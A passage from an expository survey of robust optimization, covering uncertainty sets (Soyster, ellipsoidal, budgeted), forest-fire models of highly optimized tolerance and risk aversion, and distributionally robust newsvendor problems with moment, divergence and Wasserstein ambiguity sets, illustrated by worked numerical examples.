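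These percentages look large partly because the right-hand side is so small. A shortfall of 105 is only 0.1% of the quantities involved, and it matters only if the constraint is as strict as the model assumes. Most of the 90 problems also passed the test. Still, a planner can't tell from a nominal solution alone whether it is one of the fragile ones.

Robust solutions worsened the objective only slightly. Protection against errors of 0.1% never worsened it by more than 1%, and Soyster's interval model worsened it by about as much as a less conservative model did. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) offers an explanation. Many practical problems have a large set of nearly optimal solutions. A nominal optimizer tends to pick one on the edge of this set, where a small change in the data can be disastrous, while a robust optimizer picks one further inside.

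Their example is a cantilever arm made of thin bars, which the designer wants to make as stiff as possible under a given load. Compliance measures how much the arm gives way, and the nominal design has a compliance of 1 under that load. A force one-tenth as large, applied elsewhere, can raise the compliance above 3,360. The robust design has a compliance of 1.0024 under the main load and at most 1.003 under any of the smaller forces.

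### Ellipsoidal sets

If errors are random and unrelated, they will partly cancel, so the planner can leave the most extreme combinations out of the uncertainty set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski did this with ellipsoids. For two coefficients, Soyster's set is a rectangle, whose corners represent both errors being as large as possible. An ellipse can leave out those corners. If the errors are independent with standard deviations σⱼ, the worst point of the ellipsoid gives the constraint

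Σ āⱼxⱼ + Ω √(Σ σⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b

The square root is the standard deviation of the total, and Ω is the number of standard deviations the planner keeps in reserve. For normally distributed errors, the chance of a violation is at most exp(−Ω²/2), which is 1.1% for Ω = 3 and about one in a million for Ω = 5.24. The same bound holds for any independent, symmetric errors that stay within ±dⱼ, if dⱼ replaces σⱼ.

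Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, compared the two kinds of set on an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses each ring's weight so that the response is close to 1 near the vertical and as weak as possible at lower angles. The table gives the strongest response at these lower angles. Both robust designs were built to withstand errors of 0.1% in the weights, and the ranges come from 100 random trials.

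| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Interval (Soyster) | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

The nominal design is useless in practice. For errors of 0.1% to produce a response of 536, it must rely on signals whose magnitudes add up to more than 500,000 and which almost exactly cancel, much as the large terms do in PILOT4. Robustness worsens the theoretical response, from 0.018 to 0.065 even in the ellipsoidal design, but no one could have built an antenna that achieved 0.018. The ellipsoidal design does 41% better than the interval design and withstands random errors almost as well.

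Ben-Tal and Nemirovski advise using the probability bound only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that very large ones are rare. With ellipsoids, the square root also makes the problem a conic quadratic program, which solvers handle well when the decisions are continuous but much less well when they are yes-or-no choices.

### A budget for errors

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim avoided the square root by assuming that at most Γ of the n uncertain coefficients in a constraint take their worst-case values. Setting Γ = 0 gives the nominal problem, and setting Γ = n gives Soyster's. Grid operators use a similar count in the n−K rule, which requires a power system to withstand the loss of any K components.

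The budget appears to make the problem harder, because the solver has to find the worst set of Γ errors for every plan it considers. Linear programming duality removes this difficulty:

1. For a given plan, let cⱼ = dⱼ|xⱼ| be the most that error j can add to the left-hand side. An imaginary opponent chooses fractions δⱼ between 0 and 1, with a total of at most Γ, to maximize Σ cⱼδⱼ. The maximum is the sum of the Γ largest cⱼ.
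2. The opponent's problem is a linear program, so it has a dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. The dual minimizes Γz + Σ pⱼ, subject to z + pⱼ ≥ cⱼ for every j, with z and all the pⱼ at least zero.
3. The planner needs this minimum to fit within the constraint. If any permitted values of z and pⱼ fit, the minimum does too, so the solver can choose them along with the plan.

The final constraint is

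Σ āⱼxⱼ + Γz + Σ pⱼ ≤ b, with z + pⱼ ≥ dⱼyⱼ and −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ

Suppose three errors could add 5, 3 and 2, and Γ is 2. The opponent picks the first two, which add 8. The dual gives the same total with z = 3 and p₁ = 2, since 2 × 3 + 2 = 8.

Every part of the new problem is linear, and the method also works for yes-or-no decisions. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026) explain in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* that budget sets became popular because a problem that can be solved efficiently with known costs, such as finding the shortest route, can also be solved efficiently when the costs have a budget of errors. With an arbitrary list of possible cost scenarios instead, all but trivial problems of this kind become intractable in general.

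### The chance of a violation

The plan is certain to hold if no more than Γ coefficients change. It will probably hold even if all of them do, provided that the errors are independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than dⱼ. Let ηⱼ be error j as a fraction of dⱼ, positive when it hurts the planner, and number the coefficients from the largest cⱼ to the smallest. For a whole number Γ, the argument goes as follows:

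1. The reserve is c₁ + … + c_Γ, so a violation requires Σ cⱼηⱼ to exceed this sum.
2. No ηⱼ is larger than 1. It follows that a violation also requires Σ wⱼηⱼ > Γ, where wⱼ is 1 for the first Γ errors and cⱼ/c_Γ, which is at most 1, for the others.
3. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most e^(−θΓ) times the average of e^(θΣwⱼηⱼ), for any positive θ. For independent, symmetric errors, that average is at most e^(nθ²/2).
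4. Setting θ = Γ/n gives the lowest bound, exp(−Γ²/2n).

If all the cⱼ are equal, a budget of Γ = Ω√n requires the same reserve as an ellipsoid with dⱼ in place of σⱼ, and has the same bound. If they are unequal, the budget may require a larger reserve, a drawback of keeping the problem linear.

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a knapsack problem, in which the planner picks the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item's weight could differ from its nominal value by up to 10%. The nominal optimum was worth 5,592. Full protection reduced this to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. With a budget of about 37 errors, the loss was 1.54% and the chance of overloading was at most 0.57%. The 0.57% comes from a sharper bound that they also derived, while the simple formula gives 3.4% for the same budget.

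The results for PILOT4 were less favorable. With data errors of 2%, protection worsened the optimal value by about 7%. These errors are twenty times as large as those in the NETLIB comparison of optimal values, and each constraint has few uncertain coefficients. In the constraint with the large cancelling terms, only seven uncertain terms are nonzero at the nominal optimum, and one of them makes up half the total. If the errors are uniformly distributed within ±0.1%, three standard deviations of the total come to 105, the same as the worst case, so allowing for randomness barely reduces the protection needed there.

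### Independent errors, shared errors and bias

Protecting against independent errors sacrifices little objective value because the errors partly cancel. The worst-case total of n such errors of equal size grows in proportion to n, but the typical total grows only as √n. The budgets in the table come from the simple bound and keep the chance of a violation at 1% or less.

| Uncertain coefficients | Budget Γ | Reserve as a share of Soyster's |
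|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 96% |
| 27 | 15.8 | 58% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 136 | 7% |

Correlation can invalidate the bound. For example, a truck might carry 200 equal parcels, each equally likely to be at its upper or lower weight limit, with a reserve for 43 errors. If the errors are independent, the truck is overloaded about 0.1% of the time. If there is a 10% chance that a faulty scale gave every parcel the same error, the correlation between any two errors is only 0.1, but the chance of overloading rises to about 5%. A larger reserve hardly helps unless it covers all 200 errors, because a faulty scale that reads low puts every parcel at its upper limit.

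A planner who knows about the correlation can allow for it by using the covariance matrix of the errors to shape an ellipsoid. Bertsimas and Sim suggested applying the budget to the independent sources of error, such as the scale, instead of to the individual coefficients. Then n is the number of sources, which may be small, so protection worsens the objective value more. A planner who does not know how the errors are related can use an ambiguity set that includes distributions with different correlations.

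The bound also fails if the errors do not average zero. If the parcels exceed their listed weights by an average of 30% of the maximum error, the truck is overloaded about nine times out of ten. The optimizer's curse can cause this bias when the listed weights are noisy estimates and the planner favors light items. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski make the related point that an engineer may know how measurements scatter around the true value, but a probability guarantee requires knowing how the true value is distributed given the measurement.

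Ben-Tal and colleagues also question how useful a probability guarantee is to someone who faces a risk only once. A call centre that handles thousands of calls a day can expect the long-run rate to apply, but a person who relies on a single pension fund has no repeated trials to offset a bad result.

The planner still has to choose Γ and the range of each coefficient. Fairbrother and colleagues observe that, more than 20 years after budget sets appeared, it is "largely unknown" how to construct them from data in a principled way. Their method for uncertain costs starts from a list of past observations and measures how far the budget set extends beyond the data and how far the data extend beyond the set. In their illustration these factors are 1.18 and 1.32, so the plan's worst cost over the observations is guaranteed to be at most 1.18 × 1.32 ≈ 1.56 times the lowest achievable. This guarantee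 does not require independence or symmetry, but it covers only the cases in the data and mixtures of them.

### Decisions that can wait

Planners can often postpone some decisions until they know more. Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004) extended robust optimization to such cases in *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*. The planner makes some decisions now and, for each later one, chooses a rule that sets it based on the data available by then.

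Consider a shop that sells between 80 and 120 units a week and must never run out. If it has to fix ten weekly orders in advance, it must order 120 every week and could end up with 400 unsold units. If it can place each order after seeing the previous week's sales, then with the same uncertainty set it can order 120 in the first week and afterwards replace whatever it sold. It still never runs out and never has more than 40 units left at the end of a week.

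Postponing decisions can help even when errors cannot cancel out. Nemirovski points out that each constraint in a project plan may contain only one uncertain quantity, the duration of a single task. Requiring each constraint to hold with 99% probability is then almost as strict as requiring it to hold in the worst case. A manager who can wait until a task is about to start before deciding whether to speed it up can respond to earlier delays and pay for extra workers only when necessary.

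A rule can be any function of the data, and finding the best one is intractable in general. The usual compromise is an affine rule, in which each later decision is a constant plus a weighted sum of the data known so far. *Beyond Worst-case* (2017) notes that such rules can be computed efficiently for a large class of problems. The best affine rule may perform worse than the best possible rule, but never worse than a fixed plan, because a fixed plan is an affine rule with all its weights set to zero.

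The shop's rule is affine, since each order equals the previous week's sales. It is also a simple feedback controller, and like other feedback controllers, it works less well with a delay. If sales figures arrive a week late, the shop must hold enough stock for two uncertain weeks and can have up to 80 units left over instead of 40.

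## Forest-fire models: what risk aversion and worst-case design do to large losses, 1999–2002

A robust plan in linear programming either holds or fails, and the planner gives up some performance to make failure less likely. In systems such as forests and power grids, failures also vary enormously in size, so a designer has to divide protection between frequent small losses and rare large ones. In 1999 Jean Carlson and John Doyle introduced a simple model of this choice, in which a forester decides where to put firebreaks. Maximizing the average harvest in this model leaves the forest exposed to very large fires. Other researchers then used the model to estimate how much harvest a forester would have to give up to avoid them.

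### Firebreaks where sparks are likely

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle represent the forest as a square grid in which each cell holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands on a random cell. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over all the places the spark might land. Planting more trees increases the potential harvest but also connects the forest, which lets fires spread further.

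If trees are placed at random, the yield of a large forest peaks when about 59% of the cells are planted. Above that density, one connected cluster stretches across the grid. A forester who knows where sparks are likely can get a much higher yield. Carlson and Doyle started with an empty 32-by-32 grid and added trees one at a time, always in the cell that raised the expected yield most, and reached a yield above 0.9. The trees formed compact patches separated by thin lines of empty cells, with many small patches where sparks were common and a few large ones where they were rare.

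Carlson and Doyle called this state highly optimized tolerance (HOT). A HOT forest is "robust yet fragile" because it withstands the sparks it was designed for but is vulnerable to other changes. If sparks become equally likely everywhere, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next patch. Carlson and Doyle wrote that a designer can protect against such flaws by accepting a lower yield. Nothing in the model requires the total fragility to stay constant. Carlson and Doyle described the model as "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system".

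### The best size for each patch

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out how large each patch should be. They replaced the grid with a continuous forest of total area 1. In two dimensions, their derivation has four steps:

1. Let p(r) be the probability density of a spark at position r, and s(r) the area of the patch around r. The average area burned is ∫ p(r)s(r) d²r.
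2. A firebreak costs a per unit of length. The border of a patch grows with the square root of its area, so the patch's share of the firebreaks costs 2ag√s, where g depends on the patch's shape and is close to 1.
3. Because s is constant within a patch, the integral of 1/s over any patch equals 1. The sum of the firebreak costs over all patches can therefore be written as 2ag ∫ s(r)^(−1/2) d²r.
4. The average yield is 1 minus the burned area and the firebreak cost. Setting its derivative with respect to s(r) to zero gives p = ag·s^(−3/2), or s = (ag/p)^(2/3).

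Under this rule, a place where sparks are 1,000 times less likely gets patches 100 times as large. The forester accepts the risk of a huge fire there because so rare a fire adds little to the average loss.

This rule also produces the power law. Suppose the sparks follow a two-dimensional normal distribution. The chance that a spark lands somewhere with a density below p is then proportional to p, and the rule makes p proportional to s^(−3/2). The chance of a fire of size s or more is therefore also proportional to s^(−3/2), so fires at least ten times as large are only about 32 times as rare. The tail of a normal distribution falls off far faster. Newman and colleagues confirmed the exponent in simulations on a 128-by-128 grid.

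*Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle obtained their power law only by assuming other power laws. The derivation above does assume a power law between a patch's area and its border, but that is ordinary geometry. The sparks do not have to follow a power law. Other distributions with exponential tails give nearly the same result, while sparks equally likely everywhere lead to patches of equal size. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) points out that a forester with a different objective may also get a different heavy-tailed distribution.

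### Adding risk aversion

Newman and colleagues argued that maximizing yield is a poor objective even when the spark probabilities are correct and every firebreak holds, because it makes disastrous fires too common. They compared the problem to a known result about a gambler who wins 60% of even-money bets. Staking everything on each bet maximizes the gambler's average wealth but leaves a 0.6% chance of having any money after ten bets. Staking a smaller fraction each time lowers average wealth but avoids ruin.

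In their alternative, constrained optimization with limited deviations (COLD), the forester maximizes average utility instead of average yield. The utility function is u(s) = (1 − s)^α/α, where s is the fraction of the forest that burns. Setting α = 1 gives the HOT forest again, and lower values make the forester more averse to large losses. With α = −3, losing 90% of the forest is 143 times as bad as losing half of it, compared with 1.8 times under yield maximization.

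With a fixed budget for firebreaks, the patch-size rule becomes

p · s^(3/2) · (1 − s)^(α−1) = λ

where the forester sets λ so that the firebreaks use up the budget. As s approaches 1, the last factor grows without limit if α is below 1, so no patch can cover the whole forest. The rule hardly affects small patches. For the same λ, a place that would have a patch covering 10% of the forest under α = 1 has one of 8% under α = −3. A patch of 63% shrinks to 27%.

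Newman and colleagues measured the cost in average yield on the 128 by 128 grid, with normally distributed sparks:

| Objective | Mean yield | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| HOT (α = 1) | 0.904 | 9.6% |
| COLD (α = −3) | 0.900 | 10.0% |
| COLD (α = −5) | 0.888 | 11.2% |

The first degree of risk aversion lowers yield by 0.4 percentage points and the second by 1.6, but the forester eliminates fires that destroy the whole forest and makes other very large fires much rarer. At α = −5, fire sizes follow the original power law over only about a fifth of their range. The paper does not give the size of the largest fires on this grid under each objective, so the comparison is incomplete. Risk aversion does not remove every heavy tail, since bad outcomes still followed a power law when Newman and colleagues measured them by the forester's utility instead of the burned area.

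### Why protection was so cheap

Protection takes little away from the forest in the grid model partly because the model counts only the land that firebreaks occupy, whereas real firebreaks also cost money to cut and maintain. A line of empty cells across a grid of 128 by 128 uses less than 0.8% of the land, and on a grid of N by N cells it uses 1/N. *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, by Manning, Carlson and Doyle, shows that a forester with a large enough grid could therefore divide it into patches so small that fires do almost no damage, while the firebreaks take up almost no land. This works for any distribution of sparks, so protection against every possible distribution would also use almost no land.

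Newman and colleagues warned that risk aversion could require a larger sacrifice in other models. They named two: their own continuous forest with expensive firebreaks, and a model from Doyle and Carlson's *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (2000), in which a designer divides a limited resource among different types of event. Risk aversion also cuts off the largest events in the Doyle and Carlson model, but Newman and colleagues did not quantify the sacrifice there.

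The second model, Doyle and Carlson's, fits real data better because it gives an exponent of −1/2. Newman and colleagues acknowledged that the chance of a real forest fire of size s or more falls roughly as s^(−1/2), not s^(−3/2), so a fire ten times as large is only about three times as rare. Manning and colleagues attribute the difference to the density of firebreaks. The continuous model describes forests with dense firebreaks and small fires, while most data concern large fires in places where protection is sparse. They knew of no clear example in which the continuous model's predictions had been shown to apply. The yield loss of 0.4 to 1.6 points is therefore a result about one favorable model, and weak evidence about how much yield a real forest or power grid would lose to protection.

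### When the sparks move

COLD changes how the forester values losses, but it uses the same spark odds as HOT and treats those odds as known. Newman and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that COLD would still help if the odds changed. Its largest patches are smaller than HOT's, so a spark in an unexpected place burns less, and a gap in a firebreak joins two smaller patches.

The closest later test, in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011), used a different kind of design. The researchers divided a 128-by-128 grid among separate owners, each of whom maximized the harvest from their own plot. With a single owner, this produces the HOT forest. Once the owners had settled on a layout, the researchers moved the centre of the lightning to a random cell and measured the result, repeating this 30 to 80 times. Layouts with 16 to 1,024 owners were much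 less fragile than the single owner's. Each owner had built firebreaks against neighbours' fires, so the firebreaks were spread almost evenly instead of clustering where lightning was expected.

This supports the idea that spreading firebreaks out protects against changed lightning odds, but it doesn't test the conjecture about COLD, because none of the owners was risk-averse. It also shows that a layout can protect against changed odds without protecting against large fires. Under the original odds, large fires became bigger as the number of owners increased.

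The forester may also misjudge the odds by relying on too little experience. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, simulated a population of 1,000 small forests that reproduced with random changes and competed for space. They scored one group, the "tortoises", on the average yield over every possible spark, and the other, the "hares", on the yield after a single random spark. The hares stopped keeping firebreaks where sparks were rare, so they had higher yields most of the time and took nearly all the space. When a spark landed in one of those places, it killed all the hares except the few that the simulation's rules protected. Without that protection, the hares eventually died out.

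The tortoises maximized average yield with no added caution. They survived because they used the correct odds for rare sparks, which the hares almost never experienced. In a variant of the simulation, forests that evolved under evenly spread sparks developed a roughly uniform grid of firebreaks. These forests almost never suffered large die-offs, but where sparks were concentrated, specialists outcompeted them until a rare spark wiped the specialists out. A forester who competes on short-term yield may therefore be unable to keep protection that would make up for its lost yield in the long run.

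### Three designs for the same forest

The following example, which is not taken from these papers, applies the one-dimensional patch-size rule to compare yield maximization with two designs that allow for changed odds. The forest is a strip of length 1, and each firebreak removes 0.001 of the harvest. Zone A covers 10% of the strip and receives 91% of the sparks. Zone B covers the remaining 90% and receives 9%, so the spark density p is 9.1 in A and 0.1 in B.

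In one dimension, each patch needs one firebreak whatever its length, so the average yield is 1 − ∫ ps dx − 0.001 ∫ (1/s) dx. The patch size that maximizes this yield is s = √(0.001/p). These formulas allow a fractional number of patches to keep the arithmetic simple.

**Yield optimum.** The forester trusts the known odds.

1. The patches have length √(0.001/9.1) = 0.01048 in A and √(0.001/0.1) = 0.1 in B.
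2. This takes 9.5 firebreaks in A and 9 in B, at a total cost of 0.0185.
3. The average fire burns 0.91 × 0.01048 + 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.0185, so the yield is 0.963.

**Equal patches.** The forester prepares for every possible distribution of sparks.

1. In the worst case, the spark always hits the largest patch. Call its length m.
2. The cheapest layout with no patch longer than m makes every patch exactly m long, which costs 0.001/m in firebreaks.
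3. The total loss, m + 0.001/m, is lowest when m = √0.001 = 0.0316. The yield is then 0.937 wherever the spark lands.

In the partial hedge, the forester assumes that 90% of sparks follow the known odds and the other 10% could fall anywhere. The ambiguity set contains every distribution of this form.

1. In the worst case, the unpredictable 10% all hit the largest patches, which are in B. If these have length m, B's patches add (0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1)m = 0.181m to the average fire.
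2. B's firebreaks cost 0.0009/m. The sum is lowest when m = √(0.0009/0.181) = 0.0705.
3. In A the spark density falls to 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19, so the patches there have length √(0.001/8.19) = 0.01105.
4. The 21.8 firebreaks cost 0.0218. Under the known odds the average fire burns 0.0164, so the yield is 0.962.

| Design | Firebreaks | Yield under known odds | Largest fire | Yield if every spark falls in B |
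|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield optimum | 18.5 | 0.963 | 10% | 0.881 |
| Partial hedge | 21.8 | 0.962 | 7.1% | 0.908 |
| Equal patches | 31.6 | 0.937 | 3.2% | 0.937 |

Under the known odds, 9% of sparks fall in B, so the last column also gives the average yield over the worst 5% of cases.

The partial hedge adds nearly four firebreaks in B and removes half a firebreak from A. This lowers average yield by 0.1 percentage points but raises yield by 2.6 points if every spark moves to B. Equal patches lower average yield by 2.6 points and raise yield by 5.5 points if every spark moves to B. The reduction in average yield is so large because the forester ignores what is known about A, where most fires become three times as large as under the yield optimum.

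The best design depends on the share of sparks that depart from the known odds and fall in B. The hedge beats the yield optimum once this share passes 4%, while equal patches beat the yield optimum only above 32%. At the 10% share that the hedge allows for, the hedge yields 0.956 and the yield optimum 0.955. Since the average yields are nearly equal, the main reason to choose the hedge is that its largest fire is 29% smaller.

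These reductions in average yield are larger when firebreaks cost more. If each firebreak cost 0.01 instead of 0.001, equal patches would reduce the average yield by 8.3 points instead of 2.6.

With α = −3 and the same 18.5 firebreaks as the yield optimum, risk aversion has a different effect here: the COLD rule reduces the largest fire only from 10% to 9.2% of the forest. Newman and colleagues' utility function penalizes near-total losses very heavily, but it penalizes a 10% loss much less. Limiting moderate losses requires a stronger penalty on them or a design that allows for changed probabilities.

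### Breached firebreaks

All three designs assume that exactly one spark lands and that every firebreak holds. If a firebreak between two patches in B fails, the largest fire doubles, to 20% under the yield optimum, 14% under the partial hedge and 6.3% under equal patches. Equal patches limit the damage here too, but only because they are small. The ambiguity set covers only where the spark lands, so even a design that allows for every possible distribution of sparks does not allow for a failed firebreak.

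A forester could add firebreak failures to the model. If each firebreak failed independently 10% of the time, fires would be about 22% larger on average, and the yield-maximizing patches would be about 10% shorter. But firebreaks are unlikely to fail independently, because the same drought or high wind affects all of them. If wind carries embers over every firebreak on the same day, the whole forest burns under any of the three designs.

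## Distributionally robust optimization: from Scarf's newsvendor to Wasserstein balls, 1958–2025

The partial hedge for the forest allowed for errors in the spark probabilities by assuming that one spark in ten could fall anywhere. Distributionally robust optimization applies the same idea to decisions in general. Its protection against large losses depends on which tails the ambiguity set allows.

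### Scarf's order rule

The newspaper seller in Herbert Scarf's 1958 problem knows only that demand D has mean m and standard deviation σ. Write q for the order. For a given order and mean, the distribution affects average profit only through the average shortage, meaning the number of customers who find no paper left. Scarf's rule follows from a bound on this shortage:

1. On any day the shortage is half of |D − q| + (D − q). The second term averages m − q.
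2. The average of |D − q| cannot exceed the root-mean-square distance between demand and the order, √(σ² + (q − m)²). The average shortage is therefore at most ½[√(σ² + (q − m)²) − (q − m)].
3. Demand reaches this bound if it is always the same distance from q. The worst distribution therefore has only two values, one below the order and one above it.
4. Let η be the underage cost divided by the sum of the underage and overage costs. This is also the target service level, the share of days on which the seller should meet all demand. Minimizing the worst-case cost gives q = m + (σ/2)(2η − 1)/√(η(1 − η)).

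Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give the complete rule, which also excludes negative demand. The seller should then order nothing if η is below σ²/(m² + σ²), which is 8.3% for a mean m of 100 and a standard deviation σ of 30.

The table compares Scarf's orders with the best orders for normally distributed demand. Each newspaper sells for 10, and the three service levels correspond to unit costs of 4, 1 and 0.1.

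| Target service level | Scarf's order | Normal-demand order | Worst-case demand for Scarf's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 106.1 | 107.6 | 75.5 on 60% of days, otherwise 136.7 |
| 90% | 140.0 | 138.4 | 90 on 90% of days, otherwise 190 |
| 99% | 247.7 | 169.8 | 97 on 99% of days, otherwise 398.5 |

At 60% the two orders perform almost equally well. Scarf's order earns 0.1 a day less than the normal-demand order if demand is normal, and 0.2 more in the worst case. At 99%, Scarf's order earns 6.8 a day less under normal demand but raises the worst-case average profit from 952 to 960. Demand of 398, ten standard deviations above the mean, is practically impossible under the normal model, but another distribution with the same mean and variance can produce it one day in a hundred.

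Critics object that nobody believes demand takes only two values. Das and colleagues reply that the seller uses the order, not the worst-case distribution. They show that Scarf's orders at every service level are also optimal for a single heavy-tailed distribution, a form of Student's t. Its variance is infinite, and the chance that demand exceeds w falls only as 1/w². In experiments that mixed a small share of heavy-tailed demand into an exponential or lognormal distribution, the robust order did better at high service levels than the order that was best for the original distribution.

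The rule can still work poorly at moderate service levels. Exponential demand with mean 50 also has a standard deviation of 50, so Scarf's seller orders nothing below a service level of 50% and about 50 papers just above it. The best order at a 50% service level is about 35.

### Moment sets and duality

Scarf treated the mean and variance as known, but a seller has to estimate them. In 2010 Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye proposed a set that allows for errors in both. Given an estimated mean μ̂ and covariance matrix Σ̂, it contains every distribution of Z that satisfies

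(E[Z] − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (E[Z] − μ̂) ≤ γ₁ and E[(Z − μ̂)(Z − μ̂)ᵀ] ⪯ γ₂Σ̂

The symbol ⪯ means that no weighted sum of the variables has a larger mean squared deviation than the right-hand side allows. For the newspaper seller, γ₁ = 0.04 allows a mean between 94 and 106, and γ₂ = 1.2 allows a root-mean-square deviation from 100 of up to 32.9. Delage and Ye showed how to choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. Rahimian and Mehrotra credit them with the name "distributionally robust optimization", which soon replaced older terms.

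Duality replaces the search over the infinitely many distributions in such a set, which a computer cannot check one by one, with a search over simple functions. In Scarf's problem, these are quadratic functions of demand that are never below the shortage. The average of such a function depends only on the mean and variance of demand, so it is the same for every distribution in the set and gives an upper bound on the average shortage. For the order of 106.1, one such function is (D − 75.5)²/122.5. It equals the shortage at the two worst-case demands, 75.5 and 136.7, and its average is 12.25, which equals the worst-case average shortage.

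The same approach turns many problems with Delage and Ye's set into semidefinite programs, which solvers handle efficiently. Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021) developed a general theory of such conversions in *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They derived two finite problems with the same optimal value. Solving one gives a worst-case distribution, and solving the other helps to choose the decision.

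Moment sets are broad because very different distributions can share the same moments. Even with unlimited data, Scarf's set contains the two-point distributions. Constraints on higher moments would exclude some implausible shapes, but Kuhn and colleagues note that they generally make the problem intractable. A designer who is confident that the tails are thin can instead require them to fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. The Gelbrich set, another recent type, limits the combined distance of the mean and covariance from their estimates. For a single variable this distance is √((μ − μ̂)² + (σ − σ̂)²), so a radius of 10 around an estimated mean of 100 and standard deviation of 30 admits a mean of 92 with a standard deviation of 36. Researchers have used Gelbrich sets in portfolio selection, filtering and control.

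### Reweighting the data: divergence balls

In 2013, Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues suggested a different kind of set, containing every distribution within a given distance of a reference distribution, usually that of the recorded data. They measured distance with a φ-divergence. For finitely many outcomes, this is Σ p̂ᵢ φ(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ), where p̂ᵢ is the reference probability of outcome i and pᵢ is the altered one. The function φ is convex and equals zero at 1, so any change in the probabilities adds to the distance. Choosing φ(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy.

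Suppose the seller has only three sales records, of 80, 100 and 120 papers, and orders 100 at 4 each. The profits are 400, 600 and 600, with an average of 533. A Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.059 lets the probability of the first record rise from one third to one half, which lowers the average profit to 500. With a radius above 0.148, that probability can exceed 60%, and the best order drops to 80.

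Solving the problem takes little extra work. For a radius r, the worst average loss is the minimum over λ > 0 of

λr + λ log E[exp(loss/λ)]

where the average is over the reference distribution. The only new variable is λ, however many records the seller has.

Every distribution in the Kullback–Leibler ball around these three records assigns zero probability to a demand of 79, however large the radius, because relative entropy rules out any event with a reference probability of zero. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that if the true distribution is continuous, the ball contains it with probability zero. The ball therefore cannot serve as a confidence set for such a distribution.

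Other divergences do allow unseen events. Under total variation, a radius of 0.05 lets up to 5% of the probability move to any outcome, including a day without customers. A designer can also centre a Kullback–Leibler ball on a fitted distribution instead of the data, but the ball can then include too much. According to Das and colleagues, Jose Blanchet and Karthyek Murthy showed that a ball around an exponential distribution can include tails so heavy that the worst-case average cost is infinite.

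### Moving the data: Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. A ball of radius 5 around the seller's three records therefore contains every demand distribution that can be reached by moving the records by an average of at most five papers. Demand of 79 or zero is now possible.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that for many common losses, the worst average loss over a ball of radius ε around N records zᵢ is

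min over λ ≥ 0 of λε + (1/N) Σᵢ max over z of [loss(z) − λ|z − zᵢ|]

Here λ is a price per unit of distance. For each record, an imaginary opponent looks for the value z that does the most damage after paying for the move. With the order of 100, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Each paper less in demand costs the seller 10, as long as demand is at or below 100.
2. If λ is 10 or more, no move is worth its price to the opponent. The records stay where they are, and the formula gives a profit of 533 − λε, which is 533 − 10ε at λ = 10.
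3. If λ is slightly below 10, the opponent moves the records of 80 and 100 all the way to zero. Lowering λ by one unit reduces the first term by ε but increases the rest by (80 + 100)/3 = 60.
4. For any radius below 60, the minimum is therefore at λ = 10. With ε = 5, the worst-case average profit is 483.

Several distributions attain this minimum. In one, the lowest record falls from 80 to 65. In another, demand falls from 80 to zero on one day in sixteen.

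The radius does not affect the order in this problem until it is very large. The worst case subtracts the same 10ε from the profit of any order of 80 or more, so the best order remains 100 for every radius below 53. Above that, the seller should order nothing. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove a general version of this result for newsvendor losses when demand may take any value, and credit Vishal Gupta with the observation. For radii below 53, the robust calculation makes the seller's profit forecast more cautious without adding protection.

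*A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) contrasts this ball with a variant called type-∞, which limits how far any part of the probability may move, rather than how far it moves on average. With a type-∞ radius of 5, the worst case is that all three records fall by five papers, and the best order becomes 95. This variant does protect against a general drop in demand, but it excludes the possibility of a day without customers.

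The table applies each set to the three records. The radii are in different units, so equal numbers do not mean equal caution.

| Ambiguity set | Worst-case average profit from ordering 100 | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| The three records alone | 533 | 100 |
| Same mean and variance as the records | 518 | 103.3 |
| Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.059 | 500 | 100 |
| Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.2 | 471 | 80 |
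| Total variation, radius 0.05 | 483 | 100 |
| Wasserstein, radius 5 | 483 | 100 |
| Wasserstein type-∞, radius 5 | 500 | 95 |

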